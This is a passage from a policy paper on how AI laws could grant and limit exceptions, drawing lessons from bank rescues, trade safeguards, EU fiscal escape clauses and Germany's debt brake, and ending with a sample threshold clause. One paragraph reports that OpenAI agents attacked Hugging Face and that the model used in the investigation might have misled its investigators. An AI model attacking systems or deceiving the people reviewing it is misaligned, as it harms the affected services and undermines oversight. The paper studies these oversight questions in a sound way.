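The *systemic risk exception* lifts that restriction. Under the procedure described in GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), at least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, must then determine that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that the proposed action would avoid or reduce the harm. GAO reviews every use. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank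 Failures* (2026) adds that the Secretary must notify Congress within three days and that the FDIC must recover any loss through a special levy on banks. A recent law also requires the failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on how it supervised the bank.

State officials closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on 10 March 2023 and Signature Bank two days later. About 88 percent of SVB's deposits and 67 percent of Signature's were uninsured. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve voted unanimously for the systemic risk exception, and the Treasury Secretary approved it on 12 March, so the procedure took roughly two days. The FDIC put the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors at $16.7 billion and charged it to the 110 banks that had more than $5 billion in uninsured deposits.

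GAO concluded that the rescue probably helped prevent further instability. Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed within a week and stabilized the week after. But the Federal Reserve announced an emergency lending programme on the same day as the rescue, and GAO could not separate the two effects. Some of its indicators suggest the danger was modest. Expected stock-market volatility, for example, rose less than it had several times in 2022, which could mean either that the rescue was unnecessary or that it worked.

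The Congressional Research Service warns that officials with broad emergency powers may have "itchy trigger fingers", and notes that the failure of two mid-sized banks posed little risk in isolation. The academics consulted by the Government Accountability Office generally agreed that rescuing such banks also encourages future risk-taking, because large depositors have less reason to check whether their bank is sound.

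### When all the voters want the same thing

A unanimous vote within two days may mean that the case was clear, or that everyone voting had the same reason to say yes. The Federal Reserve was SVB's main federal supervisor, and the FDIC was Signature's. GAO found in April 2023 that neither had stepped up its supervision in time. It called that supervision "inadequate", according to the legal news service JD Supra. If the failures had spread, both agencies would have faced much harsher criticism, and the Treasury Secretary would have shared the blame. None of them had to pay for the rescue. Their shared interest in saying yes makes their agreement weaker evidence that the rescue was necessary, though it doesn't prove that they acted to protect themselves.

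The voting rules also failed to confine the exception to its original purpose. Officials invoked it five times in the crisis of 2008 and 2009, never for a bank that the FDIC had taken over. They twice used it to justify programmes open to healthy banks. Congress ended this in 2010 by writing into the law that the exception applied only to failed banks that the FDIC had taken over. The earlier uses may still have been good policy, since only one part of one programme lost money.

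Requiring several officials to approve an exception protects better against abuse when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each official wrongly approves 20 percent of unjustified requests. If three officials must agree and their mistakes are independent, they approve only 0.8 percent of those requests. If the same political pressure sways all three in the same cases, they still approve 20 percent. Requiring more approvals also blocks some justified exceptions. If each official independently approves 90 percent of justified requests, all three approve only about 73 percent.

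An AI law should give somebody who would suffer from a mistaken exception a vote on whether to grant it. For a waiver from hacking tests, this could be the agency that has to help hospitals and power companies after a cyberattack. For an order to stop a model, it should be somebody who represents the model's users. Requiring signatures from three ministers in the same cabinet would add little independence.

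### The price of protecting an industry

Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a country temporarily restrict imports, a measure called a *safeguard*, when a surge of them seriously injures a domestic industry. Under the Agreement on Safeguards, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers, a national authority must hold a public investigation and show that imports caused the injury. It may not attribute to imports any injury caused by other factors, such as falling demand. The WTO's published text of the agreement also requires a prompt and detailed analysis of the case and limits the measure to what is necessary. According to a summary from Occidental College, safeguards must apply on a most-favoured-nation basis, which generally prevents a government from exempting favoured trading partners.

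According to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, a safeguard normally lasts no more than four years, or eight if extended, and the government must relax it gradually. If it lasts more than three years, the government must offer its trading partners trade concessions of similar value as compensation. If the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the exporting countries may retaliate by withdrawing concessions of their own. They usually have to wait three years, but can act sooner if imports did not rise in absolute terms or the safeguard breaks the rules.

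When a country uses a safeguard, compensation and retaliation move the cost to its other industries. If protecting steel means higher foreign tariffs on oranges, orange growers have a reason to lobby against the protection. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel for three years. The WTO ruled against them in November 2003, the European Union prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American exports, and Bush lifted the tariffs that December. He was also under pressure from American manufacturers that used steel, which had complained about prices.

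### A security exception without a price

Article XXI of GATT lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in circumstances that include trade in nuclear materials or arms, and a war "or other emergency in international relations". The country may also withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests, according to the text reproduced in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Russia* (2019). It doesn't have to investigate any injury, set an end date or offer compensation.

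For decades, no WTO panel ruled on whether anyone could review a country's use of this exception. The question came up when Ukraine complained about Russia's restrictions, between 2014 and 2016, on the transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that each country was the sole judge of its own security. The United States and Saudi Arabia made the same argument in other disputes, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills.

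The panel rejected that reading in April 2019 but ruled for Russia, as Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019) reports. The panel decided for itself whether an emergency in international relations existed, and found that one did. It let Russia judge which measures were necessary, provided that Russia acted in good faith and the measures had some plausible connection to the emergency. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, a review of the decision, argues that the ruling gives later panels a way to examine possible abuse.

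The next important test, also over steel, came in March 2018, when President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imported steel on national security grounds. Defense Secretary James Mattis had written that the armed forces needed only about 3 percent of American steel production, although he agreed that unfairly traded imports threatened national security. WTO panels ruled in December 2022 that the tariffs did not respond to a war or an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had blocked new appointments. The appeals stalled, so the rulings never became binding. Trump doubled the steel tariff to 50 percent in 2025.

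Several countries retaliated despite the exception, arguing that the US tariffs were really safeguards. But in August 2023 a WTO panel ruled that China's retaliation broke WTO rules, since the United States had not acted under the safeguard provisions. By choosing a different legal basis, the United States had protected the same industry without exposing itself to the lawful retaliation that safeguards can allow.

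### Moving to the cheapest exception

Krzysztof Pelc's *The Evolving Design of Flexibility* (2016) describes the exceptions in trade law as a menu. Governments use the temporary exceptions far more often than Article XX, which permits lasting restrictions for purposes such as protecting health but requires a country to defend them if another country challenges them. That burden may be only part of the reason, since a sudden rise in imports and a dangerous toy call for different remedies.

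The history of safeguards is clearer evidence that governments look for cheaper alternatives. The WTO explains that before the safeguards agreement, governments rarely used Article XIX, and some preferred "grey area" measures, such as persuading an exporter to limit its own sales of cars, steel or semiconductors. The agreement banned these measures, but governments could still turn to the security exception or to antidumping duties, which Rosendorff and Milner found to be the cheaper and far more popular route.

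AI regulators would have similar alternatives. If a waiver required a public finding and the approval of three bodies, a regulator could instead interpret the duty narrowly in guidance, and a government that wanted to stop a model could use export controls.

When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it did not publish what a developer had to do to gain approval. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House adviser, says the government had apparently also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies. The adviser considered the security concerns legitimate but thought even the administration did not know which safety standards would satisfy it. If a government has set no standard, no one can show that it departed from one, so it faces few consequences for an unjustified restriction.

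The law should define an exception by its effect, so that officials can't avoid the requirements by renaming it. Any decision that relieves a developer of a duty for more than, say, fourteen days would need the same finding and approvals, whether officials called it a waiver, guidance or an enforcement priority. If a security decision needs secrecy, the government could file its reasons confidentially with a court or a legislative committee. Filing them would take some effort and create evidence for a later review.

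### Who should pay for an AI exception

The cost of an exception restrains decision-makers only if they bear it, as they do in the earlier model of bias and cost. The FDIC's levy doesn't restrain the officials who invoke the exception, because healthy banks pay it. It does protect the insurance fund, and it gives those banks a reason to demand better supervision. A similar levy on AI developers could pay for repairs after a cyberattack, but it couldn't reverse the harm from a pandemic.

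The department that grants a waiver could pay from its own budget for independent monitoring of the exempted model. A minister who had to give up another programme to do so would think harder about whether the waiver was worth it. A fee from the developer would encourage waivers if the regulator kept the money, since each one would increase its income.

Trade law's principle of an equivalent concession is also useful if the concession restores some of the lost protection. A regulator that excuses a developer from a pre-release test could require it to limit the number of users, keep staff on call to shut the model down, and insure against the harm the test was meant to prevent. Retaliation between countries would be a mistake, because if France waived a safety test for one model and Germany responded by waiving one for another, both would be less safe.

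The government could compensate a developer for an emergency order if a court found that officials had no reasonable basis for it. This standard would protect officials who make honest mistakes, as the business-judgment rule protects corporate directors. Paying the compensation from the agency's own budget instead of the treasury would discourage more bad orders, but it would also discourage more good ones.

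### Separating the facts from the decision

Under US safeguard law, the International Trade Commission investigates whether imports have injured an industry, and if it finds that they have, the president decides what to do. The commission has six seats, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. For the 2018 steel tariffs, by contrast, the Commerce Department investigated, led by a secretary whom the president could fire at will.

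Under this division, a president can still refuse protection after the commission finds an injury, but cannot easily invent an injury to help a favoured industry. California's November 2026 report proposes a similar arrangement for AI. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verifiers would test models and give regulators their unredacted findings, but officials would decide whether to order a shutdown. The EU also has a separate source of facts, a scientific panel that can send alerts to the Commission. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the panel has 60 members, no more than three from any country, and that a third of them can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider.

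Separating investigators from the decision-maker means little if the decision-maker controls their jobs, budget or publications. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the White House's influence over CAISI (now CAISSI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had grown. The centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people think closer contact with the president could bring it more money and influence. It could have both and still publish its findings before the White House decides what to do about them.

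A decision-maker should be free to disagree with the investigators, since a test can be wrong and a dangerous model can also be useful. But the law should require a written explanation of any disagreement. A president who granted a waiver after the investigators had found a model unsafe would then have to defend that choice, and could not attribute it to the test results.

### When the state is the customer

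The government is hardest to trust as a judge when it wants to use the model. The Associated Press reports that Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which he says will keep the United States dominant in AI, includes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The Pentagon buys AI systems, and it had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in their dispute over military uses of Claude. Such a buyer could favour suppliers that accept its terms or punish those that don't.

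The department that will use a model can explain why it needs an exception, but it should not vote on one. A second buyer can also provide a check. The American Bazaar reports that in March 2026 California ordered its own assessment of any company that the federal government labels a supply-chain risk, and that the state may keep the company as a contractor if it disagrees with the label. California has its own interests, since its tax base includes many AI companies, but they differ from the Pentagon's.

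Individual officials have conflicts of interest too. The White House's first AI adviser in Trump's second term, David Sacks, and his deputy, Sriram Krishnan, were both venture capitalists. American criminal law bars federal officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, but the person who appointed them can waive the ban in writing. An AI law could prohibit such waivers for decisions on named models and require the interests of everyone who votes to be published.

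Very strict rules on industry ties would exclude many of the people who understand the technology. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs take jobs in the private sector and that most researchers capable of evaluating the leading systems work for the companies that build them. She wants stronger independence, but her figures show that experts without industry ties would be hard to find. A reasonable compromise is to let people with past ties give evidence, and to bar those with current shares, contracts or job offers from voting.

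### Evaluators who want to be invited back

Developers usually choose the outside evaluators who test their models. Rif Saurous of METR told the California Senate in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on AI auditors, quotes evaluators in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

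An evaluator that charges nothing may still need future access to models. When METR investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI gave it about $400,000 in computing credits, according to TNW. METR used OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than 70,000 messages, although a version of Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. METR still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so dependence doesn't always silence an evaluator. But outsiders cannot know what a more cautious evaluator would have left out.

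Letting developers choose their evaluators makes the problem worse. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares it to the bond market before 2008, when sellers could shop for the credit rating they wanted. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and each of four evaluators has an independent 25 percent chance of missing it. A developer that hires one at random has a 25 percent chance of getting a clean report. If the developer can hire all four and show the regulator only the best result, that chance rises to 68 percent. If the state instead assigns two evaluators and both must clear the model, the chance that it passes is about 6 percent.

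California's report recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, and that it revoke the licences of auditors who lack independence or expertise. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, which Anthropic supports. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest, and for several groups to have the same access as a company's own safety staff.

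There is good evidence from pollution auditing that assigning auditors works. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on audits that factories normally arranged and paid for themselves. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so assignment alone may have had a smaller effect. A chimney's emissions are also easier to recheck than an AI model's ability to design a weapon.

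Having the state assign evaluators would not help if the state wanted a particular answer. Drawing names at random from a list of qualified evaluators would prevent officials from choosing a friendly one, although a test for biological weapons needs different experts from a test for hacking. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology also says companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that other evaluators can judge their work, which she thinks would encourage more thorough reviews.

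### What the safeguards cost in time

| Safeguard | Example | Delay before action | How to shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several approvals | Systemic risk exception in 2023 | About 2 days | Appoint deputies and set a deadline for votes |
| Public investigation | US import safeguards | Normally up to 180 days for the commission's report, then 60 for the president | Allow a provisional measure |
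| Independent technical inquiry | METR's work on the Hugging Face attack | 6 days, when METR had planned 2 | Arrange access and computing power in advance |
| Assigned evaluators | California's recommendation | No record yet | Keep a list of evaluators already under contract |
| Recusal | Officials with a stake in the model | Time to find a replacement | Name alternates in advance |
| Compensation | Trade safeguards | Little, since most of the cost comes later | None needed |

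Requiring approval or an investigation first delays good exceptions as well as bad ones, while consequences that the decision-maker faces later cause little delay. The more urgent an exception is, the more it should rely on later consequences rather than prior approval. For example, a regulator can investigate fully before deciding whether to grant a waiver to a company that has known its deadline for a year.

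Trade law also lets governments act before an investigation ends. In critical circumstances, a government can impose a provisional safeguard for up to 200 days, but must refund the extra tariffs if it finds no serious injury. An AI regulator could similarly let a hospital use an untested defensive model for seven days with one official's approval, and cut off access if the other approvals did not arrive in time. A developer releasing a model for public download should have to wait for every approval, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

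## Ending an exception and reviewing its use

An exception can be justified and properly approved at the start and still last too long. Public finance has the fullest record of this, because governments invoke, extend and defend exceptions to borrowing limits in public. The EU set aside its fiscal rules for almost four years after the pandemic began, and Germany's constitutional court struck down an attempt to use pandemic credit for climate policy.

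### The EU's general escape clause

The Stability and Growth Pact, the EU's fiscal rules, limits government deficits to 3 percent of GDP. In 2011 the EU added a clause, usually called the general escape clause, for severe economic downturns. On 20 March 2020 the Commission proposed using it for the first time, and the Council agreed three days later.

In findings published on VoxEU, the European Fiscal Board, a panel of economists that evaluates how the EU applies these rules, thought the activation was justified but criticized how the clause was used. The clause was meant to give each country the flexibility it needed, but the Commission and Council applied it as a general waiver. Until spring 2021, they didn't discuss when or how it would end. They insisted that the rules still applied but took no action against governments with clearly excessive deficits.

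In June 2021 the Commission proposed keeping the clause until the end of 2022, because the recovery was uneven and countries would regain their pre-pandemic level only during that year. Commission vice-president Valdis Dombrovskis promised that it would apply in 2022 "but no longer so as of 2023", according to Agence Europe's *Return to normal application of EU fiscal rules will not take place*. Russia then invaded Ukraine, and in May 2022 the Commission proposed keeping the clause for another year.

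The invasion was a real shock, and nobody knew in May how bad the energy crisis would be. Even so, Agence Europe reported at the time that the board was not convinced of the need to extend. That October, the chair of the European Fiscal Board (2022) said that the extension had come "without a sufficient economic case being made". The European Fiscal Board's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) found that the conditions the EU institutions had set for using the clause no longer held. The EU economy had grown by more than 5 percent in 2021 and grew by another 3.5 percent in 2022. Public debt fell as a share of GDP in 2022, but much of that was due to high inflation and strong growth. In the most indebted countries, spending kept growing faster than the economy could sustain.

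Outsiders also had less information for judging the extension. From spring 2021, the Commission stopped publishing its detailed assessments of each country's budget plans. It also changed how it calculated the benchmark for spending growth, which is roughly the economy's long-term real growth rate plus inflation. The Commission normally fixes both figures in advance, but it replaced forecast inflation with actual inflation. If real growth is 1 percent, forecast inflation is 2 percent and actual inflation is 8 percent, this raises the allowed spending growth from 3 to 9 percent. The board found that the Commission had not announced the change, though the change had no legal effect in 2022 because the clause was still in force.

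The old rules returned when the clause ended after 2023, but in April 2024 the EU replaced them with a system in which each government agrees on a multi-year path for its spending.

### National clauses for defence

The new system has a national escape clause as well as a general one. A country may depart from its spending path because of exceptional circumstances outside its control, as long as its debt remains sustainable. The Council must set a time limit on the departure. In March 2025 the European Commission (2025) invited all member states to use the clause together to pay for defence. Ministers activated it for 15 of them on 8 July, little more than a year after the new rules began.

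According to Social Europe's *Europe’s Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*, 18 of the 27 EU member states had activated the escape clause by October 2026. Adnkronos' *Ue, ok Ecofin a flessibilità Italia per la difesa e l'energia* reports that ministers have since approved Italy's request, which brings the total to 19. Each country may exceed its spending path by up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year until the end of 2028, for increases in defence spending since 2021 or, in some cases, 2024. Equipment ordered by then qualifies even if it arrives later.

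These conditions are much tighter than those of the general clause, but the defence clause's purpose has already widened. In June 2026, after a war in the Middle East raised energy prices, the Commission offered to extend the clause to investments that reduce dependence on fossil fuels. *EU extends defense fiscal flexibility to energy investments* (Çakırtekin, 2026) reports limits of 0.3 percent of GDP a year and 0.6 percent over three years. This energy spending normally has to fit within the existing cap of 1.5 percent, but countries that have already reached the cap may exceed it after a further check on their debt. The European Fiscal Board (2026) replied that "energy measures do not justify fiscal loosening". Its chair, Pieter Hasekamp, told Agence Europe that defence had been a clear emergency and that the geopolitical case for energy was less obvious.

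The other problem is that Europe will probably still need larger armies in 2029. The study behind Social Europe's article, prepared for the European Parliament, concludes that the clause only postpones the spending cuts or tax rises needed to pay for those armies. The Commission projects that if Italy uses its full allowance, its deficit in 2028 will be 1.1 percentage points of GDP higher than on its original path. Italy has promised to make the necessary adjustment in its next budget plan. The board wants governments to decide how they will pay for permanently higher defence spending before the clause expires. Escape clauses suit temporary problems, and using one for a lasting need leaves the hard decision to a later government.

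### Germany's unused pandemic credit

Germany's constitution has its own borrowing limit, the *debt brake*, which Parliament adopted in 2009. It limits federal borrowing to 0.35 percent of GDP, adjusted for ordinary booms and recessions. A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, may lift the limit for a natural disaster or an unusual emergency. The event must be beyond the government's control and substantially harm its finances, and members must also adopt a plan to repay the extra debt.

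The Bundestag first declared such an emergency in March 2020. For 2021 it authorized €180 billion of borrowing, and in April it added €60 billion. The government did not need the extra money. A new coalition then proposed transferring the unused permission to borrow to the Energy and Climate Fund, which the government could draw on in later years. All €60 billion would count as debt for 2021, when the debt brake was suspended, even though the government would borrow most of it after the brake applied again. The Bundestag passed the change on 27 January 2022 and backdated it to the start of 2021.

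The government made a reasonable economic argument that the pandemic had led companies to cancel investments, and that spending on efficient buildings, clean transport and renewable energy would help the economy recover. But 197 opposition members of the Bundestag challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023) declared it void. The court gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own.

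The first was the missing causal link. Lawmakers may use emergency credit to prevent or overcome the emergency, but not to pursue general policies because a suspended debt brake offers "a favourable opportunity". The court accepted that the pandemic was an emergency and that its indirect effects could justify borrowing. It also gave lawmakers wide latitude in choosing their response, but this latitude shrinks as a crisis gets older, and they must give more detailed reasons each time they use the clause again. By early 2022 the pandemic was almost two years old, and the government had not explained what earlier payments into the fund had achieved or why the €60 billion was still unused. The fund itself dated from 2010.

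The second reason was that an emergency declaration covers a single year, and the government must borrow the money in that year or lose the permission. If the emergency continues, the Bundestag can declare it again and authorize whatever is necessary then. Without this rule, a government could authorize far more borrowing than it needed in a bad year and save the rest for a time when the limit applied. The third reason was that the Bundestag had changed the 2021 budget after 2021 was over.

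The climate fund lost the €60 billion, and the government had to find other ways to meet its commitments. The ruling came almost 22 months after the Bundestag's vote, and the court had declined to freeze the money in the meantime. In December 2023 the Bundestag declared an emergency for 2023 as well, mainly to legalize energy subsidies the government had already paid for with credit from the year before. Lawmakers can therefore satisfy the year-of-use test with a late declaration, but they have to vote on it and give their reasons.

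### What a court can check

The German court reviewed some questions much more closely than others, and most of them have a counterpart in AI law.

| Question | How closely the German court checks | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Was there an emergency beyond the government's control? | Fully | Did the event that sets off the clause occur? |
| Did it substantially harm public finances? | Whether it could, but not how much harm is substantial | Was the danger serious enough? |
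| Did the borrowing serve to overcome the emergency? | Whether lawmakers' reasons are plausible and tenable | Does this waiver help with the stated problem? |
| Did the government use the money in the right year? | Strictly | Did anyone use the exception after it expired? |
| Was the borrowing necessary and proportionate? | Not at all | Would a narrower exception have been enough? |

Courts are good at checking dates, votes and whether officials gave reasons. They can also check purpose, at least by comparing the stated reason with the measure. They usually defer to experts on predictions, such as how much a stimulus will raise growth or how likely a model is to help an attacker, and ask only whether the official's view is defensible. The German court heard economists and a representative of the federal audit office before it ruled.

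Whether a court reviews proportionality depends on whose interests are at stake. The German court declined to review it partly because the borrowing did not interfere with anyone's fundamental rights. The constitutional court of the German state of Hesse had taken a different view of Hesse's own emergency borrowing. An order to shut down a model restricts a company's property and business, so European courts would normally ask whether a milder measure would have worked. A waiver restricts nobody directly, so if lawmakers want courts to apply the same test to waivers, they should write it into the AI law.

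EU law also lets courts annul a decision for *misuse of powers*, which is very close to discretionary abuse as defined here. The challenger must produce objective, relevant and consistent evidence that an official acted mainly for an improper purpose. Such challenges rarely succeed, because the official holds most of the evidence.

Someone must also have the right to sue. In Germany, a quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask the court to review a law without showing that it harmed them. The 197 challengers made up just over a quarter. An AI law could give a similar right to a legislative minority, so that a waiver could be challenged before anyone can identify the people it will harm.

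### Closing an AI exception

An AI exception should expire on a set date, because a promise to end it later, like the one Dombrovskis made in 2021, is too easy to break. Any permission a developer has not used should lapse on the same date. Otherwise, a company could obtain a waiver for a cyber-defence model during an attack, leave it unused, and invoke it a year later to launch a consumer product.

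Before each renewal, the regulator should have to establish again that the original reason still applies and report what the exception has achieved. The German court's principle that reasons must become more detailed over time would work well here. For the first renewal of a testing waiver, the regulator might have to show that evaluators were still unavailable, and for the second, also what the developer had done to find one. A new reason should require a new exception with its own approvals. Under that rule, the Commission could not have extended the pandemic clause because of a war, or fitted energy investments into an exception for defence, without getting a new exception approved.

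A regulator should plan the return to the rule when the exception begins. If it excuses a developer from a test, it could set dates by which the developer must book an evaluator, start the test and submit the result, and limit access to the model if the developer misses one. If the regulator expects the problem that justified the exception to last, it should also start the procedure for changing the rule at the start of the exception.

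An AI regulator should publish its reasons when an exception starts, because it could easily improve them later. The German court looked at the reasons lawmakers gave while passing the law. The regulator should likewise have to defend an exception on the reasons it gave at the time, with any secret evidence under seal. It should also keep collecting and publishing information on the duty it has suspended. The EU instead cut back its country reports during the years when governments had the most freedom.

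Finally, the exception needs a reviewer with access to the evidence. The European Fiscal Board is only a partial model. The Commission appoints its members, and according to the board's description of its mandate, it advises on extending the general clause when the Commission or Council asks, though it can comment on past decisions without a request. The board complained that much of the Commission's country analysis remained in internal documents, and its doubts in 2022 did not stop the extension. A reviewer of AI exceptions should be able to see unredacted test results and publish an opinion without being asked. A renewal should take effect only after the regulator has answered that opinion in writing.

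### Signs of abuse that outsiders can count

The European Fiscal Board's staff maintain a public database that records whether each country's deficit, debt and spending meet the numerical limits, regardless of whether the country had a legal excuse for missing them. A similar register for AI would list every request for an exception, the applicant and its parent company, the result, the reason, the trigger reading and the dates. The register could still include a security case in its totals even if the details had to stay secret.

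Outsiders could look for five patterns in the register, but each has an innocent explanation that they would need to rule out first.

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Officials grant nearly every request | Only developers with strong cases apply | Compare decisions with the advice of technical staff |
| Officials renew an exception repeatedly | The emergency is continuing | Look at the latest reading of the original trigger |
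| Connected firms receive most exceptions | They are larger or have stronger cases | Compare them with similar firms that have no connections |
| Officials grant exceptions without the stated trigger | The trigger missed a real danger | See whether officials recorded the danger at the time and proposed a better trigger |
| A trigger is met and nobody acts | The reading was wrong, or acting would have done more harm | Repeat the test and ask for a written explanation |

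A high approval rate is the weakest of these signs. The Commission invited every member state to use the defence clause, so its support for those that accepted is unsurprising. A sudden change in the rate is more informative. For example, approvals of American refinery exemptions rose and fell as administrations changed.

Repeated renewals are more suspicious if the reason changes each time. Exceptions made when the trigger hasn't been met are also more suspicious if officials never try to correct the trigger. Inaction can be sensible too. The EU had good reason not to demand abrupt budget cuts from governments with excessive deficits in 2020, but the board pointed out that a formal procedure could have guided their later policies without requiring such cuts.

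Favouritism is easier to test with numbers. Suppose 100 firms apply for a waiver, 20 of them have ties to the officials in charge, and the officials grant 10. If ties made no difference, connected firms would receive about 2 of the 10 waivers, and the chance that they would receive 6 or more would be about 0.4 percent. But if only 30 of the applicants met the conditions, and 15 of those were connected, connected firms would receive 5 waivers on average, so 6 would be unremarkable. An outsider can make this comparison only if the register shows which applicants met the conditions.

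There may be too few frontier AI developers for such a test. If 6 companies apply, 2 of them are connected, and only those 2 receive waivers, this would happen by chance 1 time in 15. Even this result, the most lopsided possible, would be weak evidence. Reviewers would have to read the individual files, and the counts would mainly help them decide which to read first. The counts could also support a court challenge for misuse of powers, which needs objective evidence.

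### Exceptions that cannot be undone

When the German court voided the climate fund's credit, the government could cancel what it had not yet borrowed, and the constitution requires a plan to repay emergency debt. The effects of an AI exception may be impossible to undo. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download during a 30-day waiver, people will still have copies after the waiver ends. A finished training run is also hard to reverse, because even if the developer deletes the model, its researchers keep what they learned, and developers may already have trained other models on its output.

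An exception may be worthwhile only if the developer can withdraw the model later. Suppose a safety test takes one month, releasing the model without waiting brings a benefit of 2 units, and there is a 5 percent chance that the model is dangerous. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it when it fails the test, a dangerous model might do 10 units of harm in that month. The expected harm is 0.5 units, so early release has a net benefit of 1.5 units. If the model is downloadable, the harm continues after the test and might reach 100 units. The expected harm is then 5 units, and early release has a net loss of 3 units.

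An expiry date can make an irreversible release more likely. A developer whose testing waiver ends on 30 June has a reason to publish before then, much as European governments have a reason to sign defence contracts before the end of 2028. The law should therefore not allow time-limited waivers for publishing downloadable models. A developer would have to complete the test or persuade lawmakers to change the rule.

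The law can separate permission to train a model from permission to use it. If an exception expires during a training run, the developer could save its progress and pause. If the run itself poses little danger, the regulator could let it finish but bar the developer from releasing the model, or using it internally for anything but testing, until it passes the missing tests. This would resemble the rule that lets defence equipment arrive after 2028, except that the developer could not use what it had made until it met the original duty. Researchers would still know what they had learned from the run, so an exception for a run that might reveal dangerous new methods would need every approval before the run started.

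Regulators can often keep even urgent exceptions reversible. A seven-day emergency approval for hospitals, for example, could cover access through the developer's servers but not a downloadable copy.

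## A sample clause tested on three cases

The safeguards described so far can conflict, so this section combines them in a single clause and looks for ways it could fail. Suppose a country requires any model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP to pass a safety test before release, and requires its developer to report serious incidents (together, the "frontier duties"). The clause below allows that threshold to change. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are guesses.

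The clause uses a model's *hacking horizon*, which is METR's time horizon measured only on hacking tasks. Lawmakers in this imaginary country consider a horizon of 100 hours dangerous.

1. *Test.* A developer shall give the Evaluation Institute access to any model trained on more than 10^24 FLOP at least 14 days before releasing it or using it in its own work. The Institute shall measure its hacking horizon under Annex A, which fixes the tasks, software, computing budget, number of attempts and treatment of cheating. Changes to Annex A apply only to later tests.
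2. *Second reading.* If the reading exceeds 40 hours, a second team, drawn by lot from licensed evaluators, shall test the model on different tasks within 14 days. The developer shall not publish the model for download before then.
3. *Tightening.* If both readings exceed 40 hours, the threshold falls that day to the model's own training compute. Other models between the new and old thresholds are exempt while they test below 20 hours. Models already running on their developers' servers may stay available for 60 days while the developers complete the safety test.
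4. *Loosening.* The Board may raise the threshold, or relieve a developer of a frontier duty for more than 14 days, only if every affected model has tested below 20 hours each month for a year, the public has had 90 days to comment, and four members agree. The Board shall pay for a year's monitoring of those models from its own budget.
5. *Board.* The government appoints two members and the opposition two. The head of the cyber-defence agency is the fifth. No member may vote who has a financial interest in an affected developer or whose department buys from one.
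6. *Expiry.* A tightening lapses after 180 days. Three members may end it early, or renew it once on two new readings. Only the legislature may extend it further.
7. *Publication and review.* The Institute shall publish every reading, and the Board every vote and its reasons, within three days, filing any secret details with the court. An affected developer or a quarter of the legislature may sue, and the court shall rule within 21 days. A tightening applies during the case, but a loosening waits.
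8. *Failure of the test.* If only one of the two readings exceeds 40 hours and they differ more than threefold, a third team drawn by lot shall test the model within 30 days, and the middle reading counts. Downloads wait until then. If a model completes 90 percent of the tasks, the Institute shall adopt a harder test within 90 days. If it does not, an independent panel shall choose one within 30 more. Meanwhile existing duties continue and no loosening takes effect.

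The clause tests finished models because a training-compute threshold misses small, efficient ones, and it specifies the test procedure because GPT-6 Astra got two very different official scores on the same benchmark. If capability doubles every four months, a trip level of 40 hours leaves a little over five months before it reaches 100 hours. The second team reduces false alarms, and choosing that team by lot keeps developers from picking a lenient one. Tightening is automatic because the European Commission has never amended its threshold, despite having a duty to do so.

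Loosening is slower because wrongly exempting a dangerous model usually does more harm than a few months of extra paperwork. The charge to the Board's budget makes those who loosen the rule bear some of the cost. The Board's members have different loyalties because officials under the same pressure tend to make the same mistakes. The tightening expires because powers tend to last when their holder can renew them alone, as American national emergencies have. Prompt publication stops officials from improving their reasons later. Judges can check readings and votes more easily than predictions of danger. If the test fails, duties continue so that nobody gains by obstructing its replacement.

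### A jump in two months

On 1 February 2028, the best model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP has a hacking horizon of 12 hours. Then a better training method spreads. Alder, a small developer, trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, gives the Institute access on 27 March and plans to publish it for download on 10 April.
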